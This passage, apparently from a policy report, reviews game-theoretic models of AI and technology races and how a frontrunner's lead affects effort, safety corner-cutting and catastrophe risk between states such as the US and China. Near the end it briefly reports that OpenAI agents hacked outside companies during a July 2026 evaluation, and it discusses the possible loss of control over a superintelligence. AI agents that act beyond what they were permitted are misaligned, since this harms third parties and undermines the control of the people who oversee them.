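In these models, laggards often quit outright. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that laggards respond more gradually when progress is partly luck and each side can adjust its effort during the race. In their main model, the frontrunner always works harder than the laggard, and both work harder as the gap narrows. A second model gives the same results under certain conditions. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran a laboratory patent race and also found that effort peaked when the contestants were level.

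Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), calculates the size of the decline in similar models. One is a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting a fixed number of stages ahead. If each side's effort is 100 when they are level, then at a lead of one stage the frontrunner still puts in 100 but the laggard puts in 50. At two stages the figures are 50 and 12.5, and at three they are 12.5 and about 1.6. The laggard never stops completely, but its effort hardly matters once it is three stages behind.

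In his other model, the race ends when one side completes three stages, and that side wins the prize. The table gives each side's effort when the prize is worth 1 and cost rises with the square of effort.

| Stages left: frontrunner, laggard | Frontrunner's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 23% |
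| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

In this model, when the frontrunner first pulls a stage ahead, the laggard is somewhat discouraged and cuts its effort by more than a third, while the frontrunner speeds up slightly. The frontrunner slows down only once it leads by two stages, when it drops to little more than half its earlier pace. A laggard that is one stage behind also works harder when it is closer to the finish, with two stages left rather than three, although its chance of winning is a little lower.

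Weaker contestants may stop trying because the two sides compete for different things at each stage. In Drugov and Ryvkin's account, the frontrunner's next success brings it closer to winning outright, while the laggard's only draws it level, where it still faces the full effort of an even race. In some models, the laggard gives up as soon as it falls behind. But they also cite a model in which losing carries a penalty and players care less about the future than the present, and there the trailing side may make a last stand. They suspect that discouragement over time depends on the details of the model as much as it does in static contests.

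The gap alone doesn't determine who is really ahead, either. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied an earlier model without luck and found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which side wins depends partly on how much each values the prize, how impatient it is, and how efficiently it makes progress. A state that is somewhat behind but values the prize much more could therefore make its rival give up. Vickers also describes joint work with Harris on a race in which one side cares only about preventing the other from winning, which gives it a strategic advantage. If Beijing mainly wants to prevent an American monopoly on AGI, it may be harder to discourage than a rival that wants AGI for itself.

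The private company Celera Genomics started the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog but, by Doraszelski's (2003) account, beat the publicly funded Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000. He argued that the existing models could not explain this, because in them either past research made no difference to how the firms competed or the laggard gave way.

### Races without a finish

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studied two firms that keep innovating indefinitely, unlike firms in a patent race, which ends when one wins. The gap between them is the difference in how many innovations each has made. He found that competition is not, in general, fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests to secure a lasting lead when it is far enough ahead, and to regain the lead when it is behind. A widening gap can therefore make either firm try harder.

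Vickers found a similarly mixed result for a series of separate patent races, where the winner of each has the better technology until the next one. If the firms then compete fiercely on price, the more advanced firm keeps winning and becomes increasingly dominant. If competition is milder and each invention is only a modest improvement, the laggard may win the next race, and the lead keeps passing between firms. The laggard's willingness to continue depends here on both how far behind it is and how much an advance earns in the market.

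Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as close to a finish line because the first state to reach it could dominate the others. If Chinese leaders agree, models of races with a finish line apply, and a large enough gap gives those leaders a reason to reduce their effort. If they instead expect a long succession of better AI models, each useful but none decisive, losing the current round is a much weaker reason to stay out of the next.

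## AI race models in which a larger gap lowers the danger

The contests in the last section covered effort but not risk-taking. In models of AI races, each side decides how much safety to give up for speed, and a careless developer may cause a disaster that harms everyone. In several of these models, a wider gap makes a disaster less likely, mostly because it lets the frontrunner be careful.

### Trading safety for speed

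Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that drops every precaution can therefore make up a capability gap of at most 1.

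A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know the gap between them, Δ. If the frontrunner chooses safety s and the laggard lets it win, the laggard's average payoff is s(1 − e). To win instead, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which earns it almost s − Δ on average. So it undercuts the frontrunner only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The frontrunner therefore chooses the highest safety that still lets it win, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

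With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.2, if the frontrunner chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.3. It would prefer that almost 30% chance of success to the nothing it gets by losing. The frontrunner therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the laggard can't get ahead even by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 20% for a gap of 0.8. Halving enmity allows the same increase in safety as doubling the gap. At an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of disaster and a gap of 0.5 gives none.

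The frontrunner always wins this race, so all of the danger comes from the frontrunner. If the United States is ahead, the model describes American developers who cut corners because China is close. It is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety, while a two-year lead leaves one. But Δ is the gap between the two best teams, so if both are American, a lead over China does not improve safety in this model.

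### What the competitors know

A gap can make a race less dangerous only if the competitors can see it. Armstrong and colleagues compare the case above with two others. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', so it bases its safety level only on its own capability. In the other, teams don't even know their own capability, and all choose the same safety level. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

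| Teams, range of capability, enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider range of capabilities reduces the danger because skill then matters more and corner-cutting matters less. To the researchers' surprise, the race is never safer when teams know their own or others' capabilities than when they know neither. Teams that know everyone's capability sometimes learn that they are nearly level and abandon most of their precautions. At lower enmity, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

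Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams racing alone. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

### When the better competitor can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research that nobody has done before. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Its model keeps capability, safety and enmity but adds luck, controlled by a number m called *decisiveness*. The higher m is, the more a small advantage in score raises the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the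 time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from their equations when two states know the gap and enmity is 1.

| Gap in capability | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | Higher score always wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 58% | 76% | 80% |
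| 0.8 | 0% | 30% | 35% | 20% |

When luck dominates, cutting corners gains so little that neither state does it, so the gap makes no difference. In the other columns, a wider gap reduces the danger, but widening it from 0 to 0.2 hardly helps unless the higher score always wins. Luck also makes a race with a wide gap more dangerous, because a laggard that cuts corners sometimes wins.

The laggard becomes more reckless as the gap widens. At a decisiveness of 10, its safety level falls from 0.20 in an even race to 0.15 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.12 at a gap of 0.8. But its chance of winning also falls, from 50% to 14%, while the frontrunner's safety level rises from 0.20 to 0.73. In this model, a wider lead therefore makes the laggard take greater risks and also makes the world safer, two predictions that people who argue about China often treat as opposites.

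Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly study the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut their precautions sharply. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. In a very decisive race, a tiny cut in safety can settle the result, so two states that know they are level keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. When luck matters more, the same cut gains less, and they quickly become more careful. States that can't see their rivals' capabilities adjust less to the role of luck, because the weak ones take risks anyway.

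Decisiveness may change during a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they continued in secret. If AGI develops the same way, the gap will matter little at first, while nobody knows what works, but a great deal near the end.

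Their historical cases are weaker evidence than the mathematics. One is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 Washington had learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 of its own. This is a good example of a state increasing its effort in response to an imaginary gap, but it doesn't show that the Americans built their missiles less safely.

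### When the choice is to race or pause

Governments may not be able to choose a safety level as exact as 0.73. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, gives two states only two options. A state can race towards superintelligence at a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, at a safety level of 1. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

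Three numbers besides the gap determine what happens:

- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of the technology. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, so it can be far worse than losing the race.
- σ measures uncertainty. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations somebody always wins, and σ works as the inverse of decisiveness. A σ of 0.1 is the same as an m of 10.

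Four outcomes are possible. Both states pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". In "Trust", each state does whatever it expects the other to do, so both pausing and both racing are stable. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the outcomes below for W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The percentages are chances of catastrophe.

| Gap in capability | Catastrophe costs twice what a safe win is worth (C = 2) | Catastrophe costs six times as much (C = 6) |
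| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Trust: both pause (0%) or both race (15%) | Trust: both pause (0%) or both race (15%) |
| 0.1 | Preemption: both race (15%) | Safe Harmony: both pause (0%) |
| 0.2 | Subversion: only the laggard races (6%) | Safe Harmony: both pause (0%) |
| 0.3 | Subversion: only the laggard races (3%) | Safe Harmony: both pause (0%) |

A wider gap makes the frontrunner willing to pause to avoid a less severe catastrophe, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard will pause only if the catastrophe would be more severe, because it is likely to lose unless it races. If both states fear catastrophe enough, the frontrunner's confidence determines the outcome, and a modest lead turns an uncertain situation into a certain pause. If they fear it only moderately, a growing lead first eliminates the chance of a mutual pause and then leads to Subversion.

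Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, is safer than a mutual race because the careful frontrunner often wins. But at a gap of 0.2, the laggard wins 38% of the time under subversion, compared with 12% when both states make the same choice. An American president who built a lead in order to slow down would have to accept a similar increase in the chance of losing, and in this version of the model the loser's payoff is zero.

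Pausing is easier for both sides when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck plays a larger role. Between equally matched rivals, a certain mutual pause requires C to be about 8.9 if σ is 0.1, but only about 2.2 if σ is 0.2.

The word "pause" is misleading, though, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. If both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with perfect safety. That is more attractive than a real moratorium, in which nobody gets it, so the model probably overstates how readily states would accept one. The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

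In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that fear of catastrophe would not restrain anyone once a race is under way. If a disaster harms both sides equally, whoever causes it, the harm lowers the payoffs from deploying first and from waiting by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. Both sides then deploy even when they expect to lose by it on average. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm does affect the choice, because a state that pauses may still win, so pausing makes a catastrophe less likely. The models differ on whether one side's restraint reduces the shared danger. A frontrunner with a long lead has the best reason to think that its restraint does, but Tan doesn't examine unequal players.

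### A frontrunner that waits to be caught

In all of the models above except Tan's, a single round of choices settles the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and watch each other. Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on patent races in which a small lead could end the race. Fudenberg and Koh think their model might also apply to the United States and China.

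Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can advance at full speed. The danger of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. If the danger is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and firms that start level can't sustain permanent restraint. If the danger is high, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves.

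In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard runs at full speed until it catches up, rather than getting discouraged. This is harmless because only advances at the frontier create danger. The frontrunner slows down and lets the laggard catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety knowledge does.

A wide lead can make the frontrunner less willing to wait for the laggard. In one of the paper's examples, the frontrunner's capability is exactly at the limit of what is safe. Racing forever is worth 0.345 to it, measured against its current profits. Waiting is worth 0.370 if the laggard is 0.1 behind, but the value falls as the gap grows, and beyond a gap of about 0.29 the frontrunner does better by racing. This is because a larger gap means the frontrunner must wait longer, while its advantage shrinks, before it benefits from mutual restraint. It will wait for a laggard at any distance only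 if the danger is high enough. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, the frontrunner could become so secure that it stopped cooperating.

Whether a frontrunner would use its lead to improve safety depends on what it gains while it is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, being far ahead benefits the frontrunner only by improving its chance of building AI safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the frontrunner earns more every day it stays ahead. American AI companies are clearly in the second position, and a government that valued military superiority would be too.

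If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a new model, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who would reveal unreleased capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowledge was dangerous, because their teams could use it only to judge how many corners to cut. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use it to catch cheating.

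Most other recent models start with equal competitors, so they can't show what an existing lead does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two identical firms each decide when to stop for good. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares three identical laboratories with and without a common limit on research. In Gan's main scenario, competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, they take 69 months and the chance is 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's illustrative scenario, so they aren't estimates of the real danger.

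Gan finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace even though the gap between them was zero. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small gap is dangerous because a team that is level with its rivals can still pull ahead by being careless. Immediate publication would remove that source of danger, though Gan points out that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

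Gan also reports that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in another 2026 paper, found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the number of teams, but it doesn't address how far apart the teams are.

### Who can cause the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. They reason that a team whose AI goes wrong first has effectively won the race. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead at the time. The finding that a larger gap lowers the danger depends heavily on this assumption. At full enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' laggard takes no precautions in equilibrium, however wide the gap. A wider lead makes the world safer only because the laggard's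 reckless project never produces anything.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser's precautions count. Tests can go wrong before anyone has won, for example. In their simulations the danger rises as the loser's influence grows, partly because each state then gets less benefit from its own care. Their equations give these chances of disaster at full enmity and a decisiveness of 10:

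| Gap in capability | Only the winner's precautions count | Both sides' precautions count equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 76% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 68% |

When both sides count toward the danger, a wider gap still lowers it, but by about half as much. This is because the laggard takes no precautions at either gap, and the frontrunner can't make up for that.

Even this version averages the two sides' safety levels. It leaves out the possibility that the laggard loses the race, carries on, and later has an accident with its own system, an omission that Roussel and colleagues list among the limits of their model. A country a year behind in AI doesn't usually close its laboratories when the other side announces a success. The result can also reverse when the race unfolds over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a larger gap raises the danger if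 enmity is high.

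## The case that a laggard with some chance of winning cuts corners

Most race models in which a wider gap lowers the danger assume that only the winner gets to use the technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which a laggard can deploy a technology it only half understands during the race, and a disaster caused by either side harms both. They find that a rival that is behind but still has some chance of winning can be more dangerous than one that has drawn level.

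*Safety Not Guaranteed* is a working draft from November 2022 that its authors marked as preliminary. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists it on its website, and a 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, still cites the 2022 version.

### Deploying now or waiting

In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait. If nobody wins and there is no disaster, each state has a fixed chance, α, of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology without risk, so it wins and the race ends.

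A state that deploys also chooses which version to use. At level 2, it can use a level-2 version, the most powerful it can build, or a level-1 version, which is weaker but better understood. Stafford and colleagues compare this choice with President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. His decision improved the chance of stopping an invasion quickly but made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

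The danger rises as a state gets closer to the limit of its knowledge. If it deploys the most powerful version it can build, the chance of disaster is δ0. If it stays one level below that, the chance is smaller, δ1. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, with probability σ1 for a level-1 version and σ2 for a level-2 version. The table uses the values from one of the paper's examples (δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75), with σ1 set to 0.86.

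| Who deploys what | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laggard (level 1), level-1 version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Frontrunner (level 2), level-1 version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Frontrunner (level 2), level-2 version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

If both states try to deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides the order. The second state deploys only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.

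Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, whoever causes it. Enmity is always less than 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

### Why a laggard would take such a bad bet

The laggard in the table is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. A simplified calculation shows why it might deploy anyway. Suppose waiting means certain defeat and the laggard has time for only one attempt.

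If the laggard waits, its payoff is −e. If it deploys, it has a δ0 chance of a disaster worth −1 and a σ1 chance that nothing happens and it loses anyway. Its average payoff from deploying is therefore −δ0 − σ1e, which is better than waiting when e(1 − σ1) is greater than δ0.

When δ0 is 0.11 and 1 − σ1 is 0.14, a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 deploys because 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126, which is more than 0.11. Its average payoff is −0.884, slightly better than the −0.9 it would get by waiting and accepting defeat. A laggard with an enmity of 0.7 waits because the product is only 0.098. Deploying would give it an average payoff of −0.712, slightly worse than the −0.7 from waiting.

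Cutting corners makes sense for a laggard that expects to lose because it has little left to protect. At an enmity of 0.9, a disaster would leave it only 0.1 worse off than defeat, while a win would leave it 0.9 better off.

Waiting is more attractive in the full model because the laggard might still catch up, but less attractive because the frontrunner might cause a disaster that harms the laggard. With these values the two effects almost cancel out, so the laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.79, as in the simplified calculation.

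### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Stafford and colleagues define *low-tech performance* as 1 − σ1, the chance that a level-1 version settles the race in one attempt, by victory or disaster. They hold the chance of disaster fixed, so higher low-tech performance means a better chance of winning.

Their Proposition 2 compares two situations. In the *gap*, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. In the *tie*, both are at level 2. Which is riskier depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance:

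- If e(1 − σ1) is above a threshold, τ, the gap is riskier.
- If it is between 2δ1 and τ, the tie is riskier.
- If it is 2δ1 or less, neither carries any risk, because both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology.

The 2 in 2δ1 arises because the two states are tied. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so waiting is worth −e/2. Deploying the cautious version once reduces that expected loss by (1 − σ1)e/2 but adds a δ1 risk of disaster, so it is worth trying only if e(1 − σ1) is greater than 2δ1.

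In the paper's example, 2δ1 is 0.02 and τ comes to about 0.11. The model's equations give the following chances that the race ends in disaster. These are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous equilibrium where there is more than one.

| Enmity | Laggard's chance of winning per attempt | e(1 − σ1) | Who deploys during the gap | Chance of disaster, starting from a gap | Chance of disaster, starting from a tie |
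| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 3% | 0.014 | Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 0.021 | Nobody | 3% | 7% |
| 0.70 | 3% | 0.098 | Frontrunner, cautiously | 7% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 0.108 | Frontrunner, cautiously | 8% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 0.126 | Both | 41% | 7% |

The last two rows have the same high enmity. A laggard with a 1% chance of winning per attempt stays out, and the race is fairly safe. When its chance is 3%, it gambles repeatedly until somebody wins or there is a disaster, and the overall danger rises to 41%. If it catches up, the danger falls to 7%, because it can then use a version of the same power with a 1% risk instead of 11%.

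A laggard with no hope of winning stays out of the race, a capable but frustrated one is the most dangerous, and one that catches up may become more careful. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating, but someone slightly behind may see that cutting a corner is the only way to win.

The two possible mistakes about the gap are also very unequal in this example. When the tie is riskier, the difference is at most four percentage points, and over most of that range it is too small to show in the table. When the gap is riskier, the difference is more than 30 points. These percentages are not forecasts, because the underlying values were chosen to illustrate the pattern, and a much smaller δ0 or faster learning would change the results.

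Proposition 2 also has conditions. The cautious version must be fairly safe, the risk of the most powerful version must be neither very low nor very high, and knowledge must grow either slowly enough or quickly enough. Stafford and colleagues' calculations suggest the pattern holds more widely than they could prove.

In this model, a laggard with no hope of winning "stays out" by not deploying, but it continues its research, because research costs nothing and knowledge grows at the same rate whatever anyone does. Staying out therefore doesn't necessarily mean the laggard has been discouraged in the economists' sense. China could stay out in this way while its AI budget was still growing.

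### The frontrunner's reply

A laggard that gambles also gives the frontrunner a reason to deploy early, even if the frontrunner would have won by waiting. The laggard may cause a disaster while the frontrunner waits, but if the frontrunner deploys and wins, the race ends and the laggard gets no further attempts.

In the example with an enmity of 0.9 and a laggard that gambles in every period, the frontrunner's options during the gap lead to these overall chances of disaster:

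| What the frontrunner does | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Waits | 70% |
| Deploys the cautious version | 41% |
| Deploys its most powerful version | 52% |

The frontrunner's best choice is the cautious version. Even its most powerful version, with an 11% risk of disaster at each attempt, is better than waiting. In this example, knowledge has only a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period, so a frontrunner that waits gives the laggard many chances to gamble. Waiting would be less dangerous if knowledge grew faster.

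This is a problem for the hope that the United States would use a large lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead assumes that the United States can safely use those months to slow down. It can if China has no hope of winning, or if China fears a disaster much more than defeat. But if China is frustrated but still capable, an American pause gives it more time to deploy something dangerous, and Washington would have a safety argument for going faster. Stafford and colleagues note that this resembles the logic of preventive attack, although the frontrunner in their model can act only by deploying its own technology.

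### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

The paper's other main result is that safety research makes each use of a powerful technology less dangerous, but can also lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited. Economists call this risk compensation.

In one example, there is a gap and enmity is only 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states wait while the gap lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can. According to the model's equations, cutting the risk of each such deployment from 25% to 16% would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to 17%.

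This is less of a problem between bitter rivals, because they may already be using the riskiest versions of their systems, in which case any improvement in safety helps. So if China were a frustrated laggard already cutting corners, sharing American safety research with it would probably reduce the danger. If China were instead holding back because its systems were too unreliable, a partial improvement could increase the danger. Stafford and colleagues give the example of robotic weapons that act without human approval. Major militaries have held back from using them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest gain in reliability might change their minds.

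### How far the result extends

Some disasters mainly hurt the state that causes them. During the Second World War, as the American military changed quickly from biplanes to jets, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. If the model assumes that disasters harm only the state responsible, the frontrunner no longer has a reason to deploy early to prevent the laggard's accident. But each state can still gain by cutting corners, and Proposition 2 still holds.

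Another version removes the perfectly safe third level and allows gaps of two sizes. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest of the three if either is low.

With three states, having one frontrunner and two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, having two frontrunners and one laggard can be safest. These cases matter for AI because several countries or companies may be near the front, while this report usually considers only one frontrunner and one laggard.

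The model leaves out the cost of effort, so a state can't quit the race to save money. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a race ended when the laggard gave up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak when the laggard was close to quitting. If they are right, trying to drive China out of the race would be most dangerous just before it worked.

Stafford and colleagues say that when a laggard is ready to gamble, third countries might make the world safer by either helping it catch up or pushing it so far behind that it becomes hopeless. But they warn against treating this as general advice, so it doesn't follow that anyone should do either to China. In practice, nobody knows how near a real state is to the threshold. Helping a hopeless laggard could make it capable enough to gamble, and holding back a level rival could make it frustrated without making it hopeless.

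They would rather reduce enmity, or use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying an especially risky technology. In their model, lowering enmity never increases the danger, while either widening or narrowing the gap can. They advise using the results to recognise dangerous moments in a race and then considering every available policy. The knowledge-sharing pact that Stafford and Trager propose would be one such policy.

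### Why the two models disagree

*Safety Not Guaranteed* and Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* give nearly opposite advice about bitter rivals. Subtracting 1 from each payoff in *Racing to the Precipice* gives the payoffs in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, so the payoffs don't explain the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement arises because in the newer model the laggard can cause a disaster before anyone has won, while in the older one a beaten laggard is harmless. In the example, about 37 percentage points of the 41% chance of disaster come from the laggard's attempts during the gap. Without those attempts, the gap would look safer than the tie.

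But this can't be the whole explanation. Emery-Xu and colleagues adapted the older model so that both sides' precautions counted, and a wider gap still lowered the danger, though by less.

The models also differ on what happens when rivals are level. In the older model, each rival takes fewer precautions than the other until neither takes any. In the newer model, a state can get ahead of a level, cautious rival only by switching to its most powerful version. In the example, switching gives it the first attempt and raises its chance of winning with that attempt from 13% to 14%, but also raises the risk of disaster from 1% to 11%. The gain isn't worth the added risk, so both states stay cautious.

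A tie is therefore safe partly because states in the model have few versions to choose from. Stafford and colleagues used whole-number knowledge levels for simplicity, and they say that rivals needn't be exactly level to become more careful. But if there were many versions of slightly different power, level rivals might have more room to undercut each other, and a close race could become more dangerous. The claim that a frustrated laggard is dangerous depends less on the number of versions than the claim that a close race is safe.

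### Which assumption fits advanced AI

It is more realistic to assume that either side can cause a disaster before anyone has won. Dangerous technologies have often caused harm during development. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 100 people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked outside companies during an evaluation, before OpenAI had won the race. OpenAI was a frontrunner, but nothing about the accident suggests that a laggard couldn't have one too.

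A laggard's AI might still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger depends on how well a state understands what it deploys, so a laggard at the limit of its knowledge is as likely to cause an accident as a frontrunner at the limit of its own. This seems reasonable for automated warning systems, because even a crude one could start a war by wrongly reporting an attack. It is less convincing for the loss of control over a superintelligence, which requires a system capable of escaping control.

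The main models in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* count only the danger from the leading firm, but the paper also considers the possibility that a second firm near the frontier adds almost as much. In that case, China could be nearly as dangerous as the United States if it were six months behind, but not if it were five years behind, at least until it reached the same level.

What happens after someone wins is harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption works best if the first superintelligence lets its owner stop every other project. Aschenbrenner expects something close to this. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that others can copy or steal AI capabilities, or discover them independently, so the winner may not be able to keep a monopoly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of such systems on international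 relations are very hard to predict.

Both models end when somebody wins, so they understate the danger from a laggard if the winner can't stop its rivals. In that case, the frontrunner would also gain less by deploying early, because winning wouldn't prevent the laggard's accident. A government that wants a decisive lead for the sake of safety therefore needs a plan for its rivals' laboratories after it wins.

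Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Experiments like this can't show how much harm a reckless loser would do, because the designer of the game decides that. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, a company that finishes behind never faces the final draw for a setback, however many risks it took.

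## The case that rulers facing losses gamble

The frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* takes a dangerous chance because that is the best choice for the state as a whole. Rulers sometimes also take gambles that are bad for their states, and there are two main explanations. In *gambling for resurrection*, a ruler correctly judges that only a lucky result will keep them in power, so they choose a risky policy even though its average result is poor. *Prospect theory*, from psychology, holds that people who feel they are losing take risks they would normally refuse. This could affect even a ruler who is in no danger of losing power.

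### When only a good result will save the ruler

Gambling for resurrection is familiar from banking. The owners of an insolvent bank have a reason to make very risky loans, because they keep the profit if the loans pay off, while depositors or the government bear most of the loss if the loans fail.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. Heads of state know much more about a foreign conflict than citizens do, so citizens can't easily tell whether a decision was wise. But citizens can judge the result and remove rulers whose wars go badly. The threat of removal discourages foolish wars, but also gives a ruler who is already losing a reason to fight on.

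Suppose a ruler will stay in office only if the war ends in a draw or better. A draw scores 0 in this example, and all the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Result for the country | Average result | Ruler's chance of staying in office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settle now | −10 for certain | −10 | 0% |
| Fight on | 20% chance of +20, 80% chance of −50 | −36 | 20% |

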